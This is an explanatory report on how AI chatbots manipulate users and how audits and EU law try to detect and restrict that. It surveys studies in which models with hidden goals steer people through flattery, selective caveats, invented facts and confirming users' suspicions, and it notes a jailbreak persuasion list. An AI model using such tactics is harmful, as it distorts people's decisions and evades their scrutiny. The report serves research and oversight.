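Psychologists have had a similar argument before. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, had raised popcorn sales by more than half. He never published his data, and admitted in 1962 that he had collected too little to mean anything. But his claim had caused an outcry, and the European Union's AI Act still names subliminal techniques.

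Better experiments have found either no effect or small effects under narrow conditions. Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, gave 237 volunteers commercial tapes with hidden messages meant to improve memory or self-esteem, and switched the labels on some of them. Neither kind of tape did what its makers claimed, yet more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the way their label promised. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, found that flashing the name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were thirsty.

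Some famous results on unnoticed influence have also failed to replicate. In a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, students rearranged scrambled sentences that contained words associated with old age, and then walked more slowly down a corridor. The students could see the words but did not notice their common theme. Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more students and automatic timing in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?* (2012), and found no slowing. In their second experiment, the slowing reappeared only when the people running the sessions expected it.

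This history is a reason to ask for replications before believing that an unnoticed influence is powerful. It is weaker evidence of how strong a chatbot's influence could be, because a word flashed for a few hundredths of a second can carry hardly any information, while a customer using a chatbot reads and thinks about every sentence, even if she never learns why the chatbot selected it.

### Which tactics it uses

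Salvi and colleagues checked the chatbots' book recommendations for eleven persuasion strategies and found that some of the most effective ones are hard to notice during a conversation. Praise for the sponsored books was almost universal, but the amount of praise did not predict what people chose. The best predictor was adding doubts and caveats to descriptions of the other books, and the second best was describing those books flatly. A reader who sees a lukewarm description of one novel has no obvious reason to connect it with a different novel the chatbot is trying to sell.

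Analysts could describe these tactics even though few readers noticed them. The eleven strategies, together with measures of language such as the length of each description, accounted for all but 1.7 points of the 20.5-point difference between the chatbots that persuaded freely and those that hid their aim. Because the models chose their own strategies, the analysis cannot prove that the strategies caused the difference. It also does not explain why the chatbots that hid their aim still performed 21 points above chance.

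People mostly do not notice when a conversation partner invents facts. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so the share of inaccurate claims explained well under 1% of the variation in whether people felt lied to. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

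Being misled can improve people's opinion of the persuader. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a model talked with each of 3,996 Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and argued either for or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the case against it.

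Longer experience with an AI does not help people much unless they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the model argued either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of, and the model always argued against that answer. The table shows how often it persuaded students to give up their correct answer.

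| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could be chance, but students without feedback showed no sign of learning to distrust the bad adviser. They did have some ability to tell when the model was wrong. In the first two experiments, before the model had any track record, students sided with it in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This gap disappeared on questions where students had little confidence in their own answers, which are the questions people are most likely to ask a chatbot.

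Students who saw the answers knew afterwards how often the model had been wrong, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the always-wrong model 5.7 for having made honest mistakes and 5.9 for having been instructed to mislead them, which it had been. Flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied success. Many people fail to notice flattery when it is aimed at them, even though anyone can describe it.

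### Whether their own view has moved

Researchers rarely ask people whether a chatbot has changed their mind and compare the answers with the measured change. Some of the best evidence comes from writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted toward that side. The researchers thought the change of opinion was probably temporary.

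In later experiments on biased writing suggestions, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. This may be because a writer who accepts a suggestion then sees it in a post under her own name, and has reason to think it was her opinion all along.

Telling people that something has influenced them does not always undo the influence. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, participants chose a book and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Most people stood by their choice, perhaps because they had come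 to want the book or because they did not believe that the chatbot was the reason they had picked it.

### Warnings and training

Orchinik and Rand's warning described only one tactic, presenting information in a biased or selective way. In one of their two experiments, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, which gave no detectable extra protection. This result fits the idea that general distrust can protect people from methods they cannot describe, but the warning may also have worked by alerting them to one-sided arguments. The models in these experiments used ordinary facts and emotional appeals, so nobody has tested the warning against stranger methods. The experiments also do not show whether people became better at rejecting bad arguments or only harder to persuade of anything.

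The wording of a warning seems to matter. Jones and colleagues warned all their students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically, but those without feedback still followed a consistently wrong model about half the time. That instruction prepares people for mistakes, while Orchinik and Rand also warn them that the model may have a motive.

Longer training has shown some promise. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people act as a language model being trained, by predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing replies that would earn a reward. The tutorial also showed them examples of manipulation, emotional appeals and personalisation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, asked for money without giving a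 reason, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones.

The tutorial reduced by 42% the odds that people went along with the chatbot. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the true reduction could be anywhere from a few per cent to about 65%. The 42% figure also covers the charity, so some of the resistance was to a reasonable request.

The training does not seem to have worked by teaching people to spot what the chatbot was doing. In the hotel task, people who had taken the tutorial rated the chatbot as more ethical than the control group did, even though it steered both groups towards the same featured hotels.

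## Auditing the text a model writes

Customers often don't notice when a chatbot is manipulating them, so a bank or regulator has to check for manipulation itself. The most direct way is to measure the chatbot's propensity, which is how often manipulative cues appear in what it writes.

### How an audit works

An audit of the savings chatbot would usually have five steps:

1. The auditors choose a list of tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, and define each one.
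2. They collect replies by sending the chatbot prepared prompts, having it talk to simulated users, or sampling conversations with real customers.
3. People or a model judge label each reply with the tactics it contains. Large audits mostly use a model judge, because people would take months.
4. People label a sample of the same replies, and the auditors measure how well the judge agrees with them.
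5. The auditors report how often each tactic appeared.

The choices in the first three steps can change the reported rate a great deal, even if the chatbot stays the same.

### Choosing a list

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) list 40 persuasion techniques from social science, which they collected to test whether people could talk models into breaking safety rules. They class nine as unethical, including threats and false promises, and the other 31 as ethical, including time pressure and priming.

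Benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, tend to use shorter lists. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for six "dark patterns", or designs that push users into things they did not intend. The six are favouring the developer's own products, fostering friendship to keep people chatting, flattering their beliefs, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) sorts replies by seven kinds of harm, including economic harm and harm to autonomy. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 manipulation strategies, including inventing facts and emotional blackmail.

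An ordinary reply can get different labels under different lists. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, give the example of a student with depression who is falling behind on assignments and asks a model what to do. The model writes that it is sorry, mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, and suggests asking what help the university offers. The first row of the table gives the labels that Poungpeth and colleagues chose using Zeng's list. The other rows show what someone following each set of definitions might choose.

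| List | Likely labels |
|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Social proof (the 20 million) and evidence-based persuasion (the 40%) |
| Kran and colleagues | None, or fostering friendship if the sympathy seems excessive |
| Asif and colleagues | None, since the reply does no obvious harm |
| Yue and colleagues | Fabrication, if the model had no source for its figures |

Zeng's list and DarkBench also differ on the bank's guilt trip about what a good parent would have done. On Zeng's list it would probably be a negative emotional appeal, which counts as ethical. DarkBench has no category for it. Kran and colleagues left out "confirmshaming" (making people feel bad for declining an offer) because they think chatbots rarely do it, although they add that it may be common in models that sell subscriptions.

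### Trying to provoke manipulation

Some audits use prompts that invite bad behaviour. To test for favouritism, for instance, Kran and colleagues asked models which chatbot is best. In all, they sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three model judges label all 9,240 replies. They report that dark patterns appeared in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for two others. These figures match the labels of only one judge, GPT-4o, and the other two judges found fewer dark patterns.

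| Judge | Average across the six patterns | Changing the meaning of a text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 79% |

Three people also labelled a sample of replies. Kran and colleagues do not report how often these people found dark patterns, but the published agreement figures imply an average of about 35% of the sample, compared with about 47% for GPT-4o. For changes of meaning, the people averaged about 53% and GPT-4o about 75%. The headline rate of 48% is therefore probably too high by about a third, and the rate for changes of meaning is probably too high by more.

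Yue and colleagues tested 13 models in four-turn conversations, using 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, careers and emotional support. GPT-4o played the user. The tested model received a hidden goal, which it was told never to mention, and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 manipulation strategies. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 is about as capable as these four but scored lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

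The set-up inflates some of these scores. Two of the three most common strategies were pretending to share the user's goals and pretending to be neutral, and a model that follows an order to hide its goal can hardly avoid them. The judge also had instructions not to "give 0 lightly" and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for showing how manipulative any of them is.

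The validation also supports only comparisons. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, and some raters scored far more harshly than others. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for this, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the human scores, so the two sets shared about a fifth of their variation.

Yue and colleagues also found that users kept less of their independence in conversations with more manipulation, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. But the same judge scored both the manipulation and the user's resistance in a single reading, so finding a lot of manipulation might well have biased it toward scoring the user as less resistant.

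In a further test, instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy cut its scores for encouraging dependence by 1.4 points and for emotional blackmail by 1.0. Instructing it to push for a particular outcome raised both scores. Neither instruction changed GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user much. An audit of the bank's chatbot should use the bank's own instructions, because the same model may behave quite differently under other instructions.

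### Everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues looked for persuasion in conversations where nobody had asked for it. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions, then had a model play users who responded in 15 styles, such as venting or correcting the chatbot. They tested five chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A judge labelled each chatbot reply with up to three of Zeng's 40 techniques.

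In one audit, 7,654 of 7,657 model replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the original posts. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones. In conversations about mental health, the models relied more on encouragement. People used more negative emotion and personal testimony, and only people made threats.

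A rate of almost 100% mostly reflects how broad the list of techniques is. Giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, so a model could hardly answer a question properly without using a technique. Much of what this audit counts is rational persuasion or plain explanation. The researchers warn that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message is persuasive.

The comparison with people is also uneven. At least one of the judge's labels matched the experts' for 98% of the 53 model replies in a test set, but for only 73% of human comments, so the judge may have missed more of what people did. Only 58% of all its labels on the model replies were right.

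The change in the mix of techniques is more informative. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, the use of framing rose by 18 percentage points, and questions that prompt the user to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. An auditor who suspects that a bank has told its chatbot to sell could look for a similar shift.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so some audits use records of actual conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone: by distorting the person's beliefs, replacing the person's own value judgements, or taking over personal decisions. To protect privacy, models did the reading:

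1. A small model discarded conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe problem.
2. A larger model rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe.
3. Models summarised the flagged conversations and grouped similar ones, so that researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which the judge found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief, such as their ending a relationship because of it.

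In a typical case, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, such as being under surveillance, and Claude did so emphatically. Claude rarely made things up outright, and much of its behaviour was not manipulation in the sense of steering people towards a goal. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the earlier evidence that training on approval can reward harmful replies. However, when Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model to choose among up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering ones hardly changed.

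### Checking the judge

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be nearly useless. In DarkBench, Gemini agreed with people on 89% of replies about whether the model had flattered the user's beliefs, but it caught only 35% of the replies that people had labelled as flattery. There were so few of these that a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with people about 92% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

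κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemini's kappa for flattery was 0.27. For harmful content, which is easier to recognise, the three judges' kappas were between 0.90 and 0.98.

Sharma and colleagues report that their judge's rating was within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that rated every case "mild" would fail only on the severe ones.

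People often disagree about manipulation too, which limits how well any judge can do. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score only 35% of the time. A model judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.57. It also matters who does the labelling. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a model judge agreed with experts more closely than paid online workers did. Apologies and compliments were among the easiest tactics to label. Akbulut and colleagues found their judge was 95% accurate on one set of labelled replies but only 57% accurate against other human raters on a harder set.

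Asif and colleagues tested six models as judges by showing them 401 harmful replies and asking whether each was safe and what kind of harm it involved. The models averaged 84% on physical harm but only 71% on harm to autonomy, the kind most relevant to manipulation. All the replies were harmful, so the test did not measure false alarms.

### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 2% of the savings chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 replies, the result would be:

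| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not manipulative | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged replies, about 27%, are manipulative. This would be a serious problem for a tool that warns users during a conversation, because people would probably start to ignore the warnings if nearly three in four were false. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype of such a tool, which names the type of pressure in a reply and keeps a running count.

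The audit would also report a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one. Auditors who know the judge's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditors had put that rate at 6% instead of 5%, they would have estimated that only 0.8% of replies were manipulative.

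A second judge can help if auditors count only the replies that both judges flag. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 87% of those replies would be manipulative. The result would improve much less if both judges made the same mistakes.

The rarer the problem, the lower the false-alarm rate has to be. Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.076% could arise from false alarms alone if the whole process wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,300. They validated the judge on 350 human ratings, too few to rule this out, because a judge with no false alarms in 350 attempts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. False alarms probably don't account for most of the flags, since the summaries describe long conversations in which Claude repeatedly confirmed elaborate conspiracies. The summaries also revealed that a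 measure meant to find users who treated Claude as their master had wrongly included users who made Claude call *them* master.

### What an audit of the text can miss

An audit that uses a fixed list of tactics finds only the tactics on that list. A company needs named tactics to write rules that its staff can follow, and auditors can add new ones as they find them, but they cannot add a method that no one can describe.

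A detector trained on examples does not need a list of tactics. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), simple programs using only the words in a reply correctly identified whether it targeted a user's vulnerability about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak signal, although a more sophisticated detector might find more in the same text.

True but selective statements are also hard to catch. The bank's frightening retirement figure is accurate and relevant, so a judge that reads only the message has little basis for flagging it. Auditors can give the judge more context, such as the other figures the chatbot could have used. The judge in CogManip also read the model's private reasoning, which may show why it chose a fact. This helps only if the reasoning reliably reflects what the model does, and the Old Bailey prosecutor's reasoning did not always do so.

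A judge may share the blind spots of the model it audits. Kran and colleagues found signs that Gemini was more lenient than the other judges when Gemini models favoured their own brand. Using judges from several companies, as they did, reduces this bias. It may not remove blind spots that all the judges share, such as the weakness on autonomy that Asif and colleagues found in every model they tested. Human labels can expose these shared blind spots, but only for tactics that people recognise.

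Some tactics show up only across many conversations. Suppose the chatbot shows the frightening figure to 70% of customers who seem anxious and 20% of those who seem calm. Each message would pass an audit on its own, but the pattern would suggest the chatbot was targeting anxious people. An auditor could find this pattern by comparing what different customers saw, or by testing the chatbot with simulated customers who differ only in how anxious they sound.

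Tracking one person over time is harder. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not have seen a chatbot gain someone's trust over a year and then abuse it. An auditor could ask volunteers to share their full histories, but people who agree may differ from the customers most at risk.

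## Auditing the effect on people, and the rules that require it

To find out whether a bank's chatbot changes anyone's mind, an auditor has to measure its effect on people against a control group, because counting its guilt trips is not enough. Akbulut and colleagues measured this effect for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies and also counted the manipulative cues in its output, so their results show how well one measure predicts the other.

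### What the experiment measured

Akbulut and colleagues divided their 10,101 participants into three roughly equal groups. One group read six cards slanted towards one side. The other two talked to Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as turning the person against a policy or towards a risky investment fund. For one of these groups, they also told Gemini to use specific manipulative cues, which they call explicit steering. For the other, they gave Gemini the goal without the cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

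For people who initially disagreed with the cards or the model, a belief counted as changed if it crossed the midpoint of the 0–100 scale. For people who were neutral or already agreed, it had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Two other measures looked at what participants did. The less demanding one was signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The other involved money: British participants could give part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra £1 on the investment strategy they had chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a short trial of a food supplement.

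The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Among people who initially disagreed about a policy, 232 changed sides after talking to Gemini with only a goal and 276 did not, which gives odds of 0.84. With the cards, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of about 1.83. The percentages who changed sides were 46% and 31%, so people were not 1.83 times as likely to do so.

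The table gives the odds ratios relative to the cards, first for explicit steering and then for the goal alone. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
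| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

On policy and finance, Gemini detectably beat the cards on three of the four outcomes, whichever instructions it had. On health, it detectably beat them only at getting people to change sides, and only with explicit steering. When given only a goal, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

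The odds ratios for finance are high largely because the cards shown to the control group were weak. Only 17% of people who read the finance cards strengthened their view, compared with 58% for the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users. With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened the views of 49% of people in finance and 59% in health. It therefore strengthened the fewest views in finance, the subject where its odds ratio was highest. An audit that reports a ratio should also publish what the control group saw and how it responded.

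Results from one country also did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed detectably from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, the Indian participants were more willing to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

### Three times the cues, similar outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their model judge only on that subject. They looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was explicitly steered and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The four policy outcomes did not differ detectably between these two conditions. Across all three subjects, nine of the twelve outcomes showed no detectable difference.

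Tripling the rate of cues clearly did not triple the effect, but the extra cues may still have contributed. Explicit steering had the higher odds ratio on eleven of the twelve outcomes and tied on the other, which suggests a small advantage, although the same people contributed to several outcomes. The two versions also differed in more than their cues, since only the one without explicit steering was instructed not to deceive.

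Participants hardly noticed the difference either. On a five-point scale for balance on policy, they rated the explicitly steered model 3.5 and the other version 3.7. They found the two equally helpful.

Appeals to fear or guilt seemed to backfire, since people changed less in conversations that contained them. People changed more in conversations that contained attacks on an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty would look significant by chance. Gemini may also have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance led to the appeals. The published results are a corrected version, issued after the team found an error in how it had filtered the data.

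The counts also depend on the judge. It was only 57% accurate on hard cases, which were all replies that an earlier version had flagged, so none were obviously innocent. When experts labelled a few of these replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below 0. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned something closer to expert opinion, but 0.15 is very low.

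Correcting for random errors by the judge would probably not remove the difference between the two versions. If the judge catches 90% of cues and wrongly flags 5% of replies without any, the true rates would be about 30% and 4.5%, which are further apart than the reported ones. Missing an unlisted tactic would be a more serious problem, because Gemini could have used that tactic equally often under both sets of instructions.

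The results are a problem for any audit that relies on lists of tactics. A bank could remove two thirds of the listed cues from its chatbot, pass the audit, and still sell nearly as many five-year accounts. The cues are still worth counting, because a guilt trip damages the customer's reasoning even if she ignores the advice, but the count is a poor guide to how many customers will follow the advice.

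Counts from simulated users may also be misleading. When Akbulut and colleagues had another model play the participant, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. Part of the increase may come from harsher instructions, which the researchers could use because no real person would read the replies. A version told only to help the simulated user decide still produced cues in 1.9% of replies.

### What an effect cannot show

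Measuring the effect has the opposite weakness, because good arguments also change people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini did well on finance partly because a conversation let people engage with technical details more deeply than cards did. If so, some of the effect came from people understanding the subject better.

An auditor could partly separate the two without naming any tactic, for example by randomly assigning the savings chatbot to recommend either the account that suits a customer or one that doesn't. If the chatbot sways people equally in both cases, the quality of its reasons does not explain the effect. Gemini's tests could not show this because the funds and supplements they used involved trade-offs with no right answer.

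Another way is to test what customers know afterwards. If people who talked to the chatbot open more accounts but fewer of them can state the withdrawal penalty, something has impaired their decision, even if no one can say what. A good test result is less conclusive, because a customer might know every relevant fact and still have been moved by something else.

### How many people an audit needs

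Small effects require large audits. For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb is

n = 16σ² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of individual changes, and d is the true difference the auditor wants to detect. The 16 comes from asking for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. (The exact figure is about 15.7.) With a standard deviation of 20 points:

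| Difference to detect (points) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 6,400 |
| 0.5 | 25,600 |

To detect a one-point difference between two versions of the savings chatbot, an audit needs 12,800 participants, more than took part in all nine of Akbulut and colleagues' studies combined. Those studies averaged about 370 people per group for each subject in each country, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points.

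The same arithmetic limits their central result. Among people who initially disagreed about a policy, about 49% changed sides with explicit steering and 46% without it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 points lower with explicit steering to 9 points higher. To detect a true 3-point difference, the researchers would have needed about 4,400 such people in each group, but they had just over 500.

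A difference that small can still matter to a regulator. If a new version of the chatbot persuades one more customer in every hundred to lock up her savings, a bank with ten million customers opens 100,000 extra accounts.

### Testing for harm without causing it

Regulators care most about serious harm, which researchers are not allowed to cause on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues therefore invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and participants could lose no more than a small bonus. Participants could not leave the browser window to look anything up. At the end they watched a video that explained the deception and had to pass a quiz on it. An internal committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

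These precautions make the tests less like the situations in which manipulation does harm. Someone who stakes £1 on an imaginary fund may behave differently with a pension. Ethics committees are also least likely to let researchers manipulate the people most at risk, such as those who are newly bereaved or deep in debt. A safer design would push participants towards choices that are harmless or good for them, but a method that persuades people to buy vegetables may not persuade them to make bad investments.

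A bank could learn more by randomly giving real customers different versions of its chatbot and recording who later paid the withdrawal penalty. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exempt scientific studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli, but not tests under real-world conditions, so the EU's ban on harmful manipulation would apply to the bank's experiment.

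### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The Commission issued non-binding guidelines the same month, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus added bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

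Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal only if it meets four conditions together:

1. Someone sells it, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

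National authorities enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

The Commission describes subliminal techniques as those that leave a person unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to her decisions. This description alone would cover most methods that nobody can recognise. But nearly all the Commission's examples involve the senses, such as images flashed too quickly to notice or sounds masked by other sounds. Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act, likewise refers to audio, images and video that people "cannot perceive". A bank customer can perceive every word of a chatbot's message, even if she has no idea why it works.

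The Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" to include systems that learn manipulative techniques even if no one wanted them to. Its example of a model that exploits its training on human feedback is close to the savings chatbot. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

### Proving a method that nobody recognises

Suppose experiments show that the savings chatbot sells far more accounts than leaflets do, and that no listed tactic explains the difference. A regulator applying Article 5 would find some of its conditions easier to prove than others.

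A randomised trial could fairly easily establish that the chatbot affected customers' decisions, without explaining how. The regulator would not have to wait for the damage, because the European Commission considers it enough that a system is likely to distort decisions, judged by existing scientific methods and available information about its effect on people.

Impaired decision-making would take more work to prove. The Commission defines an informed decision as one in which the person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Testing customers' knowledge could help show whether they understood the options and risks. The last requirement is harder to meet, because customers cannot understand an effect that specialists have failed to describe. A regulator could argue that any strong, unrecognised method of persuasion automatically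 fails this requirement. The bank could reply that few people understand why ordinary advertising works on them, and that advertising is legal.

The second condition is probably the hardest, because it concerns the kind of technique used. A large effect on sales does not show that a technique is manipulative, and without a description the regulator cannot identify the bias or weakness it exploits. Evidence about how the bank built the chatbot might make up for the missing description, since the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by openness about a system's objectives. Whatever the method, a bank would be in a weak position if it rewarded its chatbot for opening accounts, hid this from customers and never tested whether they understood the product.

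The regulator would also have to show significant harm. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing £50 would rarely qualify, but being forced to sell a home almost certainly would. Whether the bank could reasonably have foreseen the harm also matters. A bank can foresee that some customers will need their savings early without knowing how its chatbot persuades them, so ignorance of the method should not be a complete defence. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about cause and harm, but does not explain in which direction.

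Article 5(1)(b) may be simpler to apply in some cases. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. If the chatbot sold unsuitable accounts mainly to confused elderly customers, the regulator could focus on who was harmed. The harm would still have to be significant, and a difference between groups might not be enough, because the Commission does not automatically treat accidental bias as exploitation.

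Consumer law sets a lower bar because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A practice can break it if it is likely to unfairly change an average consumer's purchasing decision. European courts have also held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. That principle fits the frightening retirement figure better than anything in Article 5, though a regulator would still have to explain what was unfair about the presentation.

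### The Code of Practice for the largest models

Companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply with another part of the Act. The code deals with models before anyone builds a product on them. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

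The chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It defines the risk as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect".

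An unrecognised method is easier to deal with under this definition than under Article 5, because the company has to assess what its model can do and nobody has to classify the technique. Signatories also promise open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, so an audit based only on a fixed list would not meet that commitment. They must use methods such as fine-tuning to bring out a model's full abilities, and in most cases they must also let qualified outsiders run tests. A company that took these promises seriously might train a copy of its model on people's reactions and see what the copy learned.

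The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests. That is enough time to recruit several thousand people for one conversation each, but far too little to find out whether an effect lasts or to watch a chatbot gain someone's trust over months.

Signatories must also set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, but each company chooses its own measure. One company might use points on an attitude scale and another an odds ratio, which depends heavily on what the control group reads. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes the reference to harmful manipulation but calls the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation.

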